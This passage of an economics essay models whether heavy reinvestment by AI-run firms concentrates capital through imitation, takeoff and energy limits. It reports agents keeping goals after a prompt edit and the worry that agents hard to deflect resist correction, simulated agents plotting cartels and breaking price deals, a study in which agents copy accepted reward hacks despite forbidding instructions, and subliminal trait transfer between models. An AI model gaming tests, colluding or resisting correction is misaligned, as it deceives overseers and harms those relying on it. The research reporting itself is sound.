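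The bond might not hold. In one test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without extended reasoning) kept pursuing profit, either because they missed the edit or because they gave more weight to their own past actions. An agent that follows its prompt faithfully offers no protection against whoever can edit the prompt, and in most firms that is the owner, whom the bond is supposed to restrain. An agent that deliberately ignored such edits would be a stronger bond, but Menon and colleagues worry that agents this hard to deflect would also resist correction when their goals are bad, which gives developers good reason not to sell them.

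Agents' own promises look unreliable so far. In one of Andon Labs' simulations, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later in the same run it considered proposing a cartel under the name "market stabilization". GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These agents were trying to make money and had little reason to keep their word, so an agent whose main instruction was to keep a payout rule might do better. Institutions can also get around rules that people write for them. Trammell and Patel note that American foundations can largely avoid their 5% spending rule. A lasting commitment would probably need something outside the model to enforce it, such as a trust deed that courts uphold or payment software that the owner can't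 change. The agent could then run the business freely within those limits.

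## Copying and imitation between firms and agents

A firm that keeps its payout rule can still lose its advantage, because other firms can copy the rule. Biologists use the term horizontal transmission for traits that pass between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring. Copying can make heavy reinvestment the usual policy in an economy while the firm that started it holds a modest share of the capital.

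In this example, ten firms start at equal size and all earn 20% a year, with no depreciation. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other nine reinvest 50%. The table gives their positions after thirty years.

| | Capital under the 90% rule | Share of the firm that started with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 55% | 55% |
| All nine rivals copy after five years | 100% | 14% |
| Six rivals copy after five years and three never do | 95% | 19% |

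When all nine rivals copy the first firm, it keeps the small lead it built in five years, and all ten firms then grow at the same rate. The last row, where three firms never copy, is probably the most realistic, since an owner who lives off dividends has no reason to copy a firm that pays few. Those three firms' share of all capital falls from 30% to 5%. So copying stops concentration among owners who want to grow, but it doesn't stop the other owners from losing share.

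The Price equation traces each unit of capital to the firm that held it the year before, so a rival's change of reinvestment rule falls under transmission. If all nine rivals copy the first firm's rule, the average reinvestment rate jumps from 56% to 90% in year five, and none of the jump is selection, even if they copied that firm because it was growing fast. Each rival then has capital carried over from its own previous year and a rule taken from the first firm. Boudry and Friederich had this mixed descent in mind when they treated free borrowing between engineers as a reason against a strongly Darwinian view of AI.

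### Copying whoever does best

Alchian expected firms to copy success because they can't tell in advance what will work. Copying also spares managers from making real decisions, and a manager who breaks with custom and fails has no excuse. Alchian explained conventional markups and standard operating ratios as imitations of past successes that had become rules, and a customary payout ratio would be a rule of the same kind. He compared imitation to heredity in biology. Imitation also produces novelty, because clumsy imitators sometimes stumble on something better, which others then copy.

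*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998) analyzes how people with very little information should copy each other. In its model, each individual repeatedly picks an action with an uncertain payoff. Between rounds, each one sees the action and payoff of one other individual, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the probabilities of each action's payoffs. Under the best of these rules, an individual switches actions only by copying, never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs.

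Let pᵢ be the fraction of individuals who use action i, πᵢ its expected payoff, and α and ω the lowest and highest possible payoffs. If everyone in a large population uses Schlag's rule, then approximately

change in pᵢ each round = pᵢ(πᵢ − average π)/(ω − α)

Game theorists call this the replicator dynamic. It has the same form as the equation for capital shares, xᵢ(gᵢ − average g). A rule that spreads through this kind of copying follows the same path as a rule that spreads because its holders grow faster than others, but at a different speed.

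Imitation can spread a reinvestment rule much faster than accumulation alone. Suppose firms compare their growth over the past year, which always lies between −20% and +30%, and heavy reinvestors grow 2 percentage points faster than the rest. Accumulation alone would take about 110 years to raise the heavy reinvestors' share of capital from 10% to half. If every firm compares itself with one other firm each year, the fraction of firms using the heavy rule rises from 10% to half in about 55 years. Monthly comparisons would cut that to under five years if each one were as informative as a full year's results, which is optimistic.

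A cruder rule, copying anyone who did better, can spread the worse action. Suppose a safe action always pays 20, while a risky one pays 100 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 40. A safe player who meets a risky one switches 40% of the time, and a risky player who meets a safe one switches 60% of the time, so the safe action takes over although it pays half as much on average. Schlag's rule corrects for this by giving the risky action's large wins more weight. With the same numbers, the safe player switches 32% of the time and the risky player 12% of the time.

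Economists who study markets have mostly left out copying. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain this by comparing how fast people learn from one another with how fast they trade. In a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, learning may be faster, so the spread of ideas drives prices. In a large financial market, trading may be much faster, so the movement of wealth between traders matters more. Blume and Easley also doubt that the replicator dynamic describes real imitation, except under unlikely assumptions about what people can observe.

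Their timing argument leads to the opposite conclusion for reinvestment. A trader can lose a fortune to a better-informed one in an afternoon, but differences in reinvestment shift capital by only a few percentage points a year. A board can copy a payout policy at its next meeting, and an operator can copy one into an agent's prompt in a minute. Among firms that want to grow, copying will therefore usually be faster than selection.

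### What a rival can see

The doubt about whether imitators can observe each other's reinvestment strategies is harder to answer. Listed companies publish their dividends, but private firms mostly don't, and an AI agent's payout rule may be in a prompt that only its operator sees. Schlag's analysis helps somewhat, because one version of the best rule requires an individual to see the other party's action but not its payoff. An individual who earned x switches to the other party's action with probability (ω − x)/(ω − α), where α and ω are the lowest and highest possible payoffs.

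Rivals see growth most easily, and growth can come from debt. Suppose a firm owns 100 of capital, borrows another 100 at 5%, and earns 20% on all of it. After interest, its income is 35. If it reinvests half and keeps borrowing in proportion, it grows by 17.5% a year. A firm without debt that earns the same 20% and reinvests 80% of its income grows by only 16%. A rival that copied the first firm's payout policy but not its debt would grow by 10%.

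Imitators can also mistake luck for good policy. Suppose two firms' expected growth differs by 2 percentage points, and luck moves each firm's yearly growth by a standard deviation of 20 points, as among the French manufacturers in Dosi and colleagues' data. The firm with the better policy would grow faster in only about 53% of single years and in about 59% of ten-year periods. Someone who copied a single successful AI company would therefore have little evidence that its reinvestment policy caused its success.

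The effect of imitation also depends on the imitator's goal. A board that copied the companies with the highest shareholder returns would tend to copy slow growers, because Cooper, Gulen and Schill found that the companies whose assets grew fastest had poor returns. Imitation would then lower reinvestment while accumulation raised it.

*Social contagion and the survival of diverse investment styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) presents a model in which ideas about investing reproduce. Each investor picks one of two styles with some fixed probability, called the investor's philosophy. Investors who earn more pass their philosophy on to more people. A generation is the time an idea takes to spread, which might be weeks or minutes.

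If the number of new followers equals the return, the philosophy with the highest expected log growth takes over. The Kelly rule maximises the same quantity, so copying and accumulation favour the same risk-taking in this case. The winning philosophy is often a mixture, which keeps both styles in use indefinitely.

But ideas can also spread for reasons that have little to do with wealth. Hirshleifer and colleagues compare such an idea to a virus that spreads at its host's expense. They show that if very high returns attract disproportionately many followers, investment styles with more volatile returns become more common.

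Suppose one strategy gains 10% every year, and another gains 60% one year in five and loses 10% in the other years. The second compounds at about 1% a year. If people copy only investors who have just gained more than 50%, they will all choose the second strategy. A payout policy that happened to accompany a spectacular success could spread in the same way, regardless of its merits.

### Copying the average

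Many firms do roughly what other firms do instead of copying the best performer, which weakens selection by reducing the differences it acts on.

Suppose each firm moves its reinvestment rate toward the capital-weighted average at a rate c, so that

dsᵢ/dt = −c(sᵢ − average s)

Across all capital these moves cancel, so copying by itself leaves the average where it was. Each gap between two firms shrinks as e^(−ct), and the variance, which is an average of squared gaps, shrinks as e^(−2ct). Selection adds r·Var to the average each year, as the Price equation showed. Adding this up over all future years gives a total of about

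r·Var/(2c)

With the three firms from the first section (r = 20%, variance 0.0267) and c = 10% a year, selection raises the average by a total of approximately 2.7 percentage points. The exact figure is 2.6, because capital moving toward the top firm also slightly reduces the variance. Without copying, selection would eventually have raised the average by 20 points, from 70% to 90%.

| Rate at which firms move toward the average | Time for a gap to halve | Selection's total effect on average reinvestment, by the formula | Exact total effect | Final capital share of the firm that starts at 90% |
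|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 13.3 points | 10.4 points | 87% |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.3 points | 5.1 points | 61% |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.7 points | 2.6 points | 47% |
| 25% | 2.8 years | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 39% |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 36% |

If firms copy each other at a rate of c per year, each firm's share stops changing at the level it would have reached after 1/c years of selection without copying. At c = 10%, that is ten years of selection. The formula overstates selection's effect when copying is slow, because selection itself then removes much of the variance.

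The outcome depends only on the ratio of r to c. If the return rises from 20% to 100% and c stays at 10%, the total effect is 10.4 points, as in the first row. Selection therefore has a larger effect in a faster-growing economy unless copying speeds up in proportion. Firms probably would copy faster, at least where software agents set policy, because an agent can read about a rival's practice and propose the same change that day. Nobody seems to have measured c for payout policies, in human firms or AI ones.

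A preference for conformity can also slow or prevent the spread of better strategies. Hirshleifer and colleagues simulated eleven investment philosophies over 20,000 generations, starting with 90% of investors holding the same one. Without conformity, the best philosophy soon took over. When investors were less willing to follow ideas far from the average, inferior philosophies stayed popular for long stretches, and share prices drifted away from fundamental values. The best philosophy could also have died out before it became common. Similarly, a firm that reinvests an unusually large share of its profits might fail to spread its policy because its shareholders see other firms paying dividends and demand them too.

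They also simulated a taste for novelty, which had the opposite effect. When investors paid extra attention to ideas that few people held, no philosophy took over in the long run, and prices went through repeated bubbles.

### Many firms on one model

Variation in reinvestment rates can be missing from the start. If many firms let the same AI model decide how much profit to keep and how much to pay out, they will tend to choose similar rates even without copying each other.

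Suppose each firm's reinvestment rate falls halfway between the rate its owner wants and its model's default rate. If every firm uses the same model, the variance of their rates is a quarter of the variance of the rates owners want, and selection is a quarter as fast as it would be if owners set the rates themselves. If the owners leave the decision entirely to the model, the variance is zero.

Sharing a model could also make selection on reinvestment more effective if owners set payout rates themselves and use the model only to pick investments. The firms would then earn similar returns and have good and bad years together, so most of the remaining difference in their growth would come from how much profit each one keeps. That would remove much of the noise that makes the effect of reinvestment hard to detect in data on human firms.

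There is little evidence on how much using the same AI models makes firms behave alike. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on cheating, in which different models reacted very differently to the same situation.

### What AI agents copy from one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

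The label affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This resembles Alchian's imitation of observed success, except that the agents were copying an official mark of success based on a broken test. Rejection did not stop the copying, since an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

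Cheating spread between agents more readily than it lasted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A policy that agents pick up from one another would probably have to be written into a prompt or charter to last the decades that selection on reinvestment takes.

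Whether agents copied depended most on the model. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested copied cheats that had been accepted, as did two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If most firms ran on a model that copied readily, a new investment policy might spread to all of them within days.

This is strong evidence that agents copy one another, but weak evidence about what they would copy from an investor. The cheat solved an immediate problem, and agents could see at once from the record that it worked. High reinvestment pays off years later, if at all, and an agent told to keep a payout rule may have no reason to adopt a rival's. Warnings from honest agents also slowed the spread, but they worked much less well once the record marked a cheat as accepted. In the networks, where no submission carried a label, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds when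 honest agents posted warnings, and 30% when they kept silent. In teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

AI systems can also pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, had it generate data, and removed every explicit reference to the animal from that data. A "student" model trained on the data came to share the preference. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that had started from different random weights.

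Tang and colleagues found that subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, can occur between model families but is much weaker there. They trained small models on number sequences from a teacher and compared them with control models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students became more likely than any control to name the teacher's preferred animal, and the typical increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two came from different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent within one model, and possible across models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

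The concern for investment policy is that firms starting from the same open model and training their versions on each other's output could converge on the same attitude to saving, even if nobody had written anything about saving. This effect seems minor compared with the prompt, because an animal preference in a tiny model is very different from a payout rule in a large one, and an owner's explicit instruction would presumably override a slight tendency.

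### Copying rivals' technology

Companies already copy one another's models on a large scale through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it considerably shortens development and cuts its cost. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common, neutral practice by which models learn from one another (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated distillation methods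 (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

Whatever the reason, the gap between the leaders and everyone else is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes models whose weights anyone can download and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimates about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds six to seven months for cybersecurity.

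These lags measure ability, which affects the return on capital (r) more than the reinvestment rate (s). A rival that can match a leader's model within months will soon earn about the same return. Differences in r then shrink and s accounts for more of the difference in growth, which helps selection act on reinvestment. But each release renews the lead, as Mozilla notes of the gap in general. A company that stays three months ahead may keep earning more than its rivals, even though they soon match each advance.

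Copying also gives rivals part of the benefit of a firm's reinvestment. Suppose two AI companies each have 100 of capital and earn 20 a year. The leader reinvests 18 in better models, and the follower reinvests 10. Without copying, the leader's capital grows 8 percentage points faster. If the follower can copy a quarter of what the leader builds, its capital grows by 14.5 instead of 10, and the leader's advantage falls to 3.5 points.

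How much of a firm's advantage leaks to rivals depends on what the firm buys. A rival can distil a model's skills through its public interface, but it can't copy a data centre or a power station that way. High reinvestment should therefore give the most lasting advantage to firms that invest in physical capital, and the least to firms that invest in software whose output anyone can buy. An AI agent that holds shares in other companies also loses less from copying than a developer does, because it can hold shares in both the copiers and the company they copy.

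## How much time selection needs and whether takeoff leaves it

If a group of firms keeps reinvesting heavily and no rival copies the strategy, the group's share of all capital will rise. But if the group is small, the rise would be barely noticeable for a long time because the group has little capital to compound.

Let every firm earn the same return r, and let the group reinvest a larger fraction of its income than everyone else, by a gap of Δs. Leaving out wear and tear, capital inside the group grows r·Δs a year faster than capital outside it. If the group's share is x, the ratio of inside to outside capital is x/(1 − x), which gamblers call the odds. The logarithm of the odds rises by r·Δs every year, so getting from a share x₀ to a share x₁ takes

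T = [ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀))] / (r·Δs)

Going from 1% to 50% of all capital moves a group's odds from 1:99 to 1:1, so the top of the fraction is ln 99, or about 4.6. If the group reinvests 90% and everyone else 70%, this takes 230 years at a 10% return and 23 years at a 100% return. Going from 50% to 99% takes equally long. A group that starts with a millionth of all capital has a ten-thousandth as much as one that starts with 1%, but at a 10% return it needs only three times as long to reach 50%, or about 690 years.

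A 100% return is far more than most businesses earn, but it is close to some estimates for an economy without human workers. *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the first in a series by the physicist Damon Binder, argues that once machines do all the work, growth can go no faster than physical capital can reproduce itself. One can calculate that rate from government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, which is about what a 100% return and 70% reinvestment would give. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes, and estimates that the fastest possible doubling would take four to eight months. Most economists expect far slower growth, and *AI industrial takeoff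 part 1* describes the usual forecast as a few percentage points of growth at best.

### Counting in doublings of capital

In both the 230-year case and the 23-year case, total capital doubles about 24 times before the group owns half of it.

To see why, follow the capital outside the group. Over the time T it grows by a factor of e^(s·r·T), where s is the rate at which outsiders reinvest. Total capital is always the outsiders' capital divided by 1 − x. Putting in the formula for T gives

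doublings = (s/Δs) × log₂(final odds / starting odds) + log₂((1 − x₀)/(1 − x₁))

For the example, this is 3.5 × 6.63 + 0.99, or 24.2 doublings. The return r drops out because it speeds up the economy's growth and the shift in shares by the same factor. With faster growth, selection takes less calendar time but the same number of doublings.

The gap between the two reinvestment rates matters far more. The table shows how long a group that reinvests 90% takes to grow from 1% to half of all capital.

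| What the other firms reinvest | Doublings of total capital | Years at a 10% return | Years at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 9.3 | 115 | 11 |
| 70% | 24 | 230 | 23 |
| 80% | 54 | 460 | 46 |
| 85% | 114 | 919 | 92 |

Selection works within three doublings of the economy against firms that pay out most of their income, but against firms nearly as thrifty as the thriftiest, it would take more doublings than any physical economy could go through.

 

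Depreciation that is equal for all firms doesn't change how fast shares shift, but it slows the growth of total capital. At a 10% return and 5% depreciation, the group still needs 230 years to go from 1% to half of all capital, but total capital doubles only 7.6 times in that time. At a 100% return with the same depreciation, it doubles 22.5 times. The number of doublings is therefore independent of the return only if depreciation rises in proportion to it. That may be roughly what would happen. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a summary of an interview with Binder, says it would make sense to build cheap, disposable infrastructure in a fast-growing economy. The example needs somewhere between 8 and 24 doublings, depending on depreciation.

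### How many doublings there is room for

People use about 20 terawatts of power. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 8,700 times as much, or 13 doublings. The Sun's whole output is about 380 trillion terawatts, 44 doublings above current use. If each unit of capital keeps needing the same amount of energy, these figures also limit how many times capital can double.

Suppose a group starts with 1% of all capital and reinvests 90% of its returns, while everyone else reinvests 70%. With no depreciation, the group would hold only about 12% of all capital when the economy used as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth, and 96% when it used the Sun's whole output. If depreciation were half the return, the group would already hold 90% at the sunlight limit. Whether selection can finish on Earth therefore depends heavily on how fast machines wear out.

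The assumption about energy is the weakest part of this calculation. Capital can become more valuable without using more power, as computer chips have done for decades. To fit 24 doublings of capital into 13 doublings of energy, the energy used per unit of capital would have to fall about 2,200-fold. Chips have improved by more than that, but steel smelting and water pumping would reach their minimum possible energy use long before that.

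The limit is tighter than this because land covers only 29% of the Earth's surface and solar panels might turn a quarter of the light into electricity. Together, these remove almost four of the 13 doublings. Fusion reactors could supply more energy, but releasing as much heat on the ground as the Earth receives from the Sun would make the planet unlivable. Growth beyond that point would have to happen in space.

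Vinding's *The future of growth* describes the physicist Tom Murphy's observation that American energy use grew by about 2.9% a year over some 350 years, though more slowly since about 1980. That is roughly 14 doublings. Murphy's projection uses 2.3% a year, a tenfold rise each century, and at that rate world energy use would take about 390 years to double 13 more times. If capital doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, 13 doublings would take 13 years.

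Energy also limits the speed of growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* points out that an economy running on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels can produce the energy that went into making them. If that takes six months and all the energy goes into new panels, the fastest possible growth rate is 200% a year. Selection at a gap of 0.2 would then need at least eleven years to take a group from 1% to half.

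### After growth stops

Selection can continue after total capital stops growing, because machines still wear out and owners who replace more than they lose gain share from those who replace less. Suppose that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the return falls until the average owner's reinvestment covers the loss. If a group with 12% of all capital reinvests 90% of its returns while the others reinvest 70%, its capital would grow by a little over 1% a year while theirs shrank slightly. The group would own half of all capital after about 155 years.

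Assets that don't wear out, such as land, are different, because an owner who pays out 30% of the rent and saves the rest never has to sell any land. If every owner does this, nobody can buy land, and each owner's share stays the same. Shares change only if some owner spends more than their income.

Frank Ramsey's 1928 conjecture about patience explains how a patient owner can gain share even when total wealth is not growing. Suppose the stock of assets is fixed, and a patient owner spends 2% of their wealth each year while an impatient one spends 4%. If the patient owner holds 12% of the assets, the two together spend 3.76% of total wealth a year. Nothing is invested in new assets, so the existing ones must yield that same 3.76%. The patient owner spends 2% and uses the rest to buy assets from the impatient owner, who spends slightly more than they earn. The log odds of the patient owner's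 share rise by 0.02 a year, so that share reaches half in about a century.

In 1980 the economist Robert Becker studied households that differ in patience, earn wages and can't borrow against them. He showed that in the long run the interest rate settles at a level just high enough for the most patient household to hold its wealth. That rate is too low for everyone else, so they sell, which leads to the full concentration that Mitra and Sorger proved.

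When an AI firm has a payout rule, its owners are patient or impatient in this sense, not the firm itself. After growth ends, a firm's reinvestment rate matters less than whether its owners sell their shares.

### Patience, beliefs and slow markets

In financial markets, patience is only one of the traits that decide who ends up with the wealth. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combines it with beliefs and risk aversion into a single number, the survival index. In the standard form of such models, the index is

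I = ρ + γ·g + e²/2

where ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion, g is the economy's average log growth rate, and e is the investor's error about average growth, divided by how much growth varies from year to year. The investor with the lowest index survives in the long run, and the others' share of wealth shrinks toward nothing.

Risk aversion appears in the index because, in these models, it also measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Someone who dislikes unevenness and expects to be much richer later saves less now. At 2% growth, a difference of 0.1 in γ adds 0.2 percentage points to the index. At 50% growth it adds 5 points, so risk aversion could matter more than patience in a very fast-growing economy.

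Mistaken beliefs put investors at only a small disadvantage. Suppose growth varies by 3 percentage points from year to year, and an investor misjudges the average by 0.3 points. Then e is 0.1, and the error adds half a percentage point to the index. With log utility (γ = 1), the investor's share of wealth would take about 440 years to fall from a half to a tenth against an otherwise identical rival with correct beliefs. A discount rate half a percentage point lower than the rival's would cancel the disadvantage. In Yan's own calibrations, selection was also "excessively slow", and even slight differences in preferences allowed an investor with badly wrong beliefs to dominate the market.

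Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, found something similar for investors who feel losses more strongly than gains. These investors avoid stocks, earn less and eventually disappear, but after 100 years they still hold more than half of their initial share of wealth on average. A 2% difference in the patience parameter is enough to let them take over instead. A modest difference between the two groups in willingness to postpone consumption has the same effect, because it opens a gap of almost two percentage points in their saving rates.

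Small differences in saving outweigh fairly large differences in judgement, which favours selection on reinvestment. But at ordinary returns this selection still takes a very long time, and a takeoff could happen well before it has had much effect.

### What a fast takeoff does to the leader's share

Forecasters disagree about when a takeoff might start. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. In the same month, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. They were forecasting different things, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks. It also matters little for selection before takeoff, because at a 10% return, twelve more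 years would raise the heavy reinvestors' share only from 1% to about 1.3%.

The speed of the takeoff matters more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI systems could improve AI software, which would then improve the next systems faster. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill suggesting that better software adds research capacity faster than new ideas become harder to find, which would make progress accelerate. If those estimates held after full automation of AI research, and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

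*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which higher economic output funds more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Over six years, selection would raise the group's share from 1% to 1.13% at a 10% return, and to only about 3% at a 100% return.

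A short lead in time can become a large lead in ability if progress speeds up. If progress sped up tenfold and a follower stayed about three months behind, the delay Raschka measured for open-weight models, the gap in ability would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that growth could become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he points out that each round of improvement takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. If that time can't shrink toward zero, only finitely many improvements fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord regards that as the default.

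Keeping its delay constant doesn't help a follower much. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle adds the square of the current ability, so a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A rival that is always one cycle behind trails by a factor of 2, then 3, then 7, then 43.

Starting positions would also matter more, because saving would have no time to change them. Trammell and Patel expect that once poor countries can no longer catch up by putting underused labour to work, countries' relative incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person. Within a country, the kinds of assets people owned would matter. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which contributes nothing to building computers or robots.

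### RAND's model of decisive advantage

A rival can't make up for a large technological gap by saving more, because no firm can reinvest much more than its whole income without outside money. A firm that already reinvests 70% of its income can raise its growth rate by at most 43% by reinvesting all of it, while differences in technology have no such limit.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma models how such gaps develop between two economic blocs that save the same fixed fraction of income. The leader begins with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. It has a decisive economic advantage when these leads reinforce one another and keep growing until the follower can't restore the balance.

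Leaving hardware aside, two equations describe the core of the model:

growth of technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

growth of deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap

The gaps are logarithms. λ₁ and λ₂ show whether each lead fades (negative) or grows (positive) by itself, β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ (unrelated to Yan's impatience) is how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Even if both leads fade by themselves, they grow without limit when β × ρ exceeds λ₁ × λ₂. If each lead fades at 20% a year, this happens whenever β and ρ are both above 0.2.

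Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The blocs converged in about 21% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those cases, 96% had a positive λ₁, meaning that better AI directly sped up further progress, and they took about ten years on average. In most of the rest, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, which let it use and improve its AI more, but this took longer.

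These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose. λ₁ varied evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations had self-accelerating technology from the start. Roughly three quarters of those produced a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Sytsma had no data on β or ρ and let both vary from 0 to 1. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which mechanisms produce dominance than about how likely dominance is.

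Because the two blocs save at the same rate, the model can't show whether a thriftier follower would catch up. A cruder calculation gives some idea. Let D be the logarithm of the leader's overall lead, let it feed on itself at a rate λ, and let the follower reinvest more by Δs. Then

dD/dt = λ·D − r·Δs

The follower catches up only if the lead D starts below r·Δs/λ. With λ at 0.25 and a reinvestment gap of 0.2, the leader escapes if it starts more than 8% ahead at a 10% return, or at more than 2.2 times the follower's level at a 100% return. Treating technology and capital as one lead is a big simplification, but it captures an important difference between extra reinvestment, which adds the same amount each year, and a self-reinforcing lead, which adds more as it grows.

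Consider a leader that loses its technological advantage after becoming 100 times as rich as a follower. If the follower then reinvested 90% of its income and the leader 70%, the follower would need 23 years to catch up at a 100% annual return, and 230 years at 10%. Sytsma notes that if the leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

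### Slower takeoffs

Several things could slow a takeoff. Chan and colleagues list the computing power needed for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models assume researchers can divide their work without limit, so that doubling their number always speeds progress by the same proportion. It still expects an explosion, but probably a later one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes another common assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models.

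A slower takeoff keeps more rivals in business for longer, because a firm three months behind isn't far behind when progress is gradual. This preserves the variety that selection needs, but a slower takeoff also means lower returns and slower selection. At a 10% return, selection would take 230 years, which is longer than most governments and legal systems have lasted, and owners would have to keep their property throughout.

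Governments also have more time to act. Sytsma tested what happens when a follower that has fallen five times behind tries to slow the leader by restricting its access to chips and its ability to expand. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-accelerating technology, but in only 12% with it. Governments that can interrupt this kind of accumulation can presumably also interrupt accumulation through thrift.

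### Fast growth with many owners

Selection on reinvestment can act most strongly when production grows very fast but no single developer gains a runaway technological lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one way this could happen: when organisations share improvements, AI progress can become self-amplifying across the field even if no organisation could achieve this alone. Returns would then be similar across firms, as they are when rivals distil one another's models, and reinvestment would matter more.

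If capital returned 100% a year and a group with 10% of it reinvested 90% of its returns while everyone else reinvested 50%, the group would own half of all capital within six years. Countries would face the same pressure, and Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any of them to hold back growth. If one of two equal economies limited itself to 5% growth a year while the other doubled annually, its share of their combined output would fall from half to 4% in five years.

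A fast takeoff in software could also come before the industrial growth. Selection would then start from whatever distribution of capital the takeoff left. Suppose a leader emerges with 90% of all capital and reinvests 70% of its income, while the other owners have equally good technology and reinvest 90%. After 13 doublings of total capital, with no depreciation, the leader's share would fall to 45%. A leader that started with 99% would still have 88%, and one that started with everything would keep it all because it would have no competitors. In the first two cases, the leader could also keep its share by reinvesting 90% itself.

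## Secure property over the time selection takes

At a 10% return, the heavy reinvestors in the earlier example need 230 years to go from 1% of all capital to half of it. Over that time they would almost certainly go through a war, a revolution or a confiscatory tax. Whether that keeps them from reaching half depends more on whose capital is lost than on how much.

### Whose losses count

Suppose a war destroys half of every owner's capital. An owner who had 12% of the total still has 12%, so selection carries on from where it was. It may speed up, because scarce capital usually earns more. A yearly tax that takes the same fraction of everyone's capital also leaves shares unchanged, provided the government doesn't hand the money back as capital.

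If the government does hand it back, in equal amounts per person, the tax pulls shares together much as wages do. Let τ be the tax rate and p the fraction of people who reinvest heavily. Their share of capital, x, then changes by

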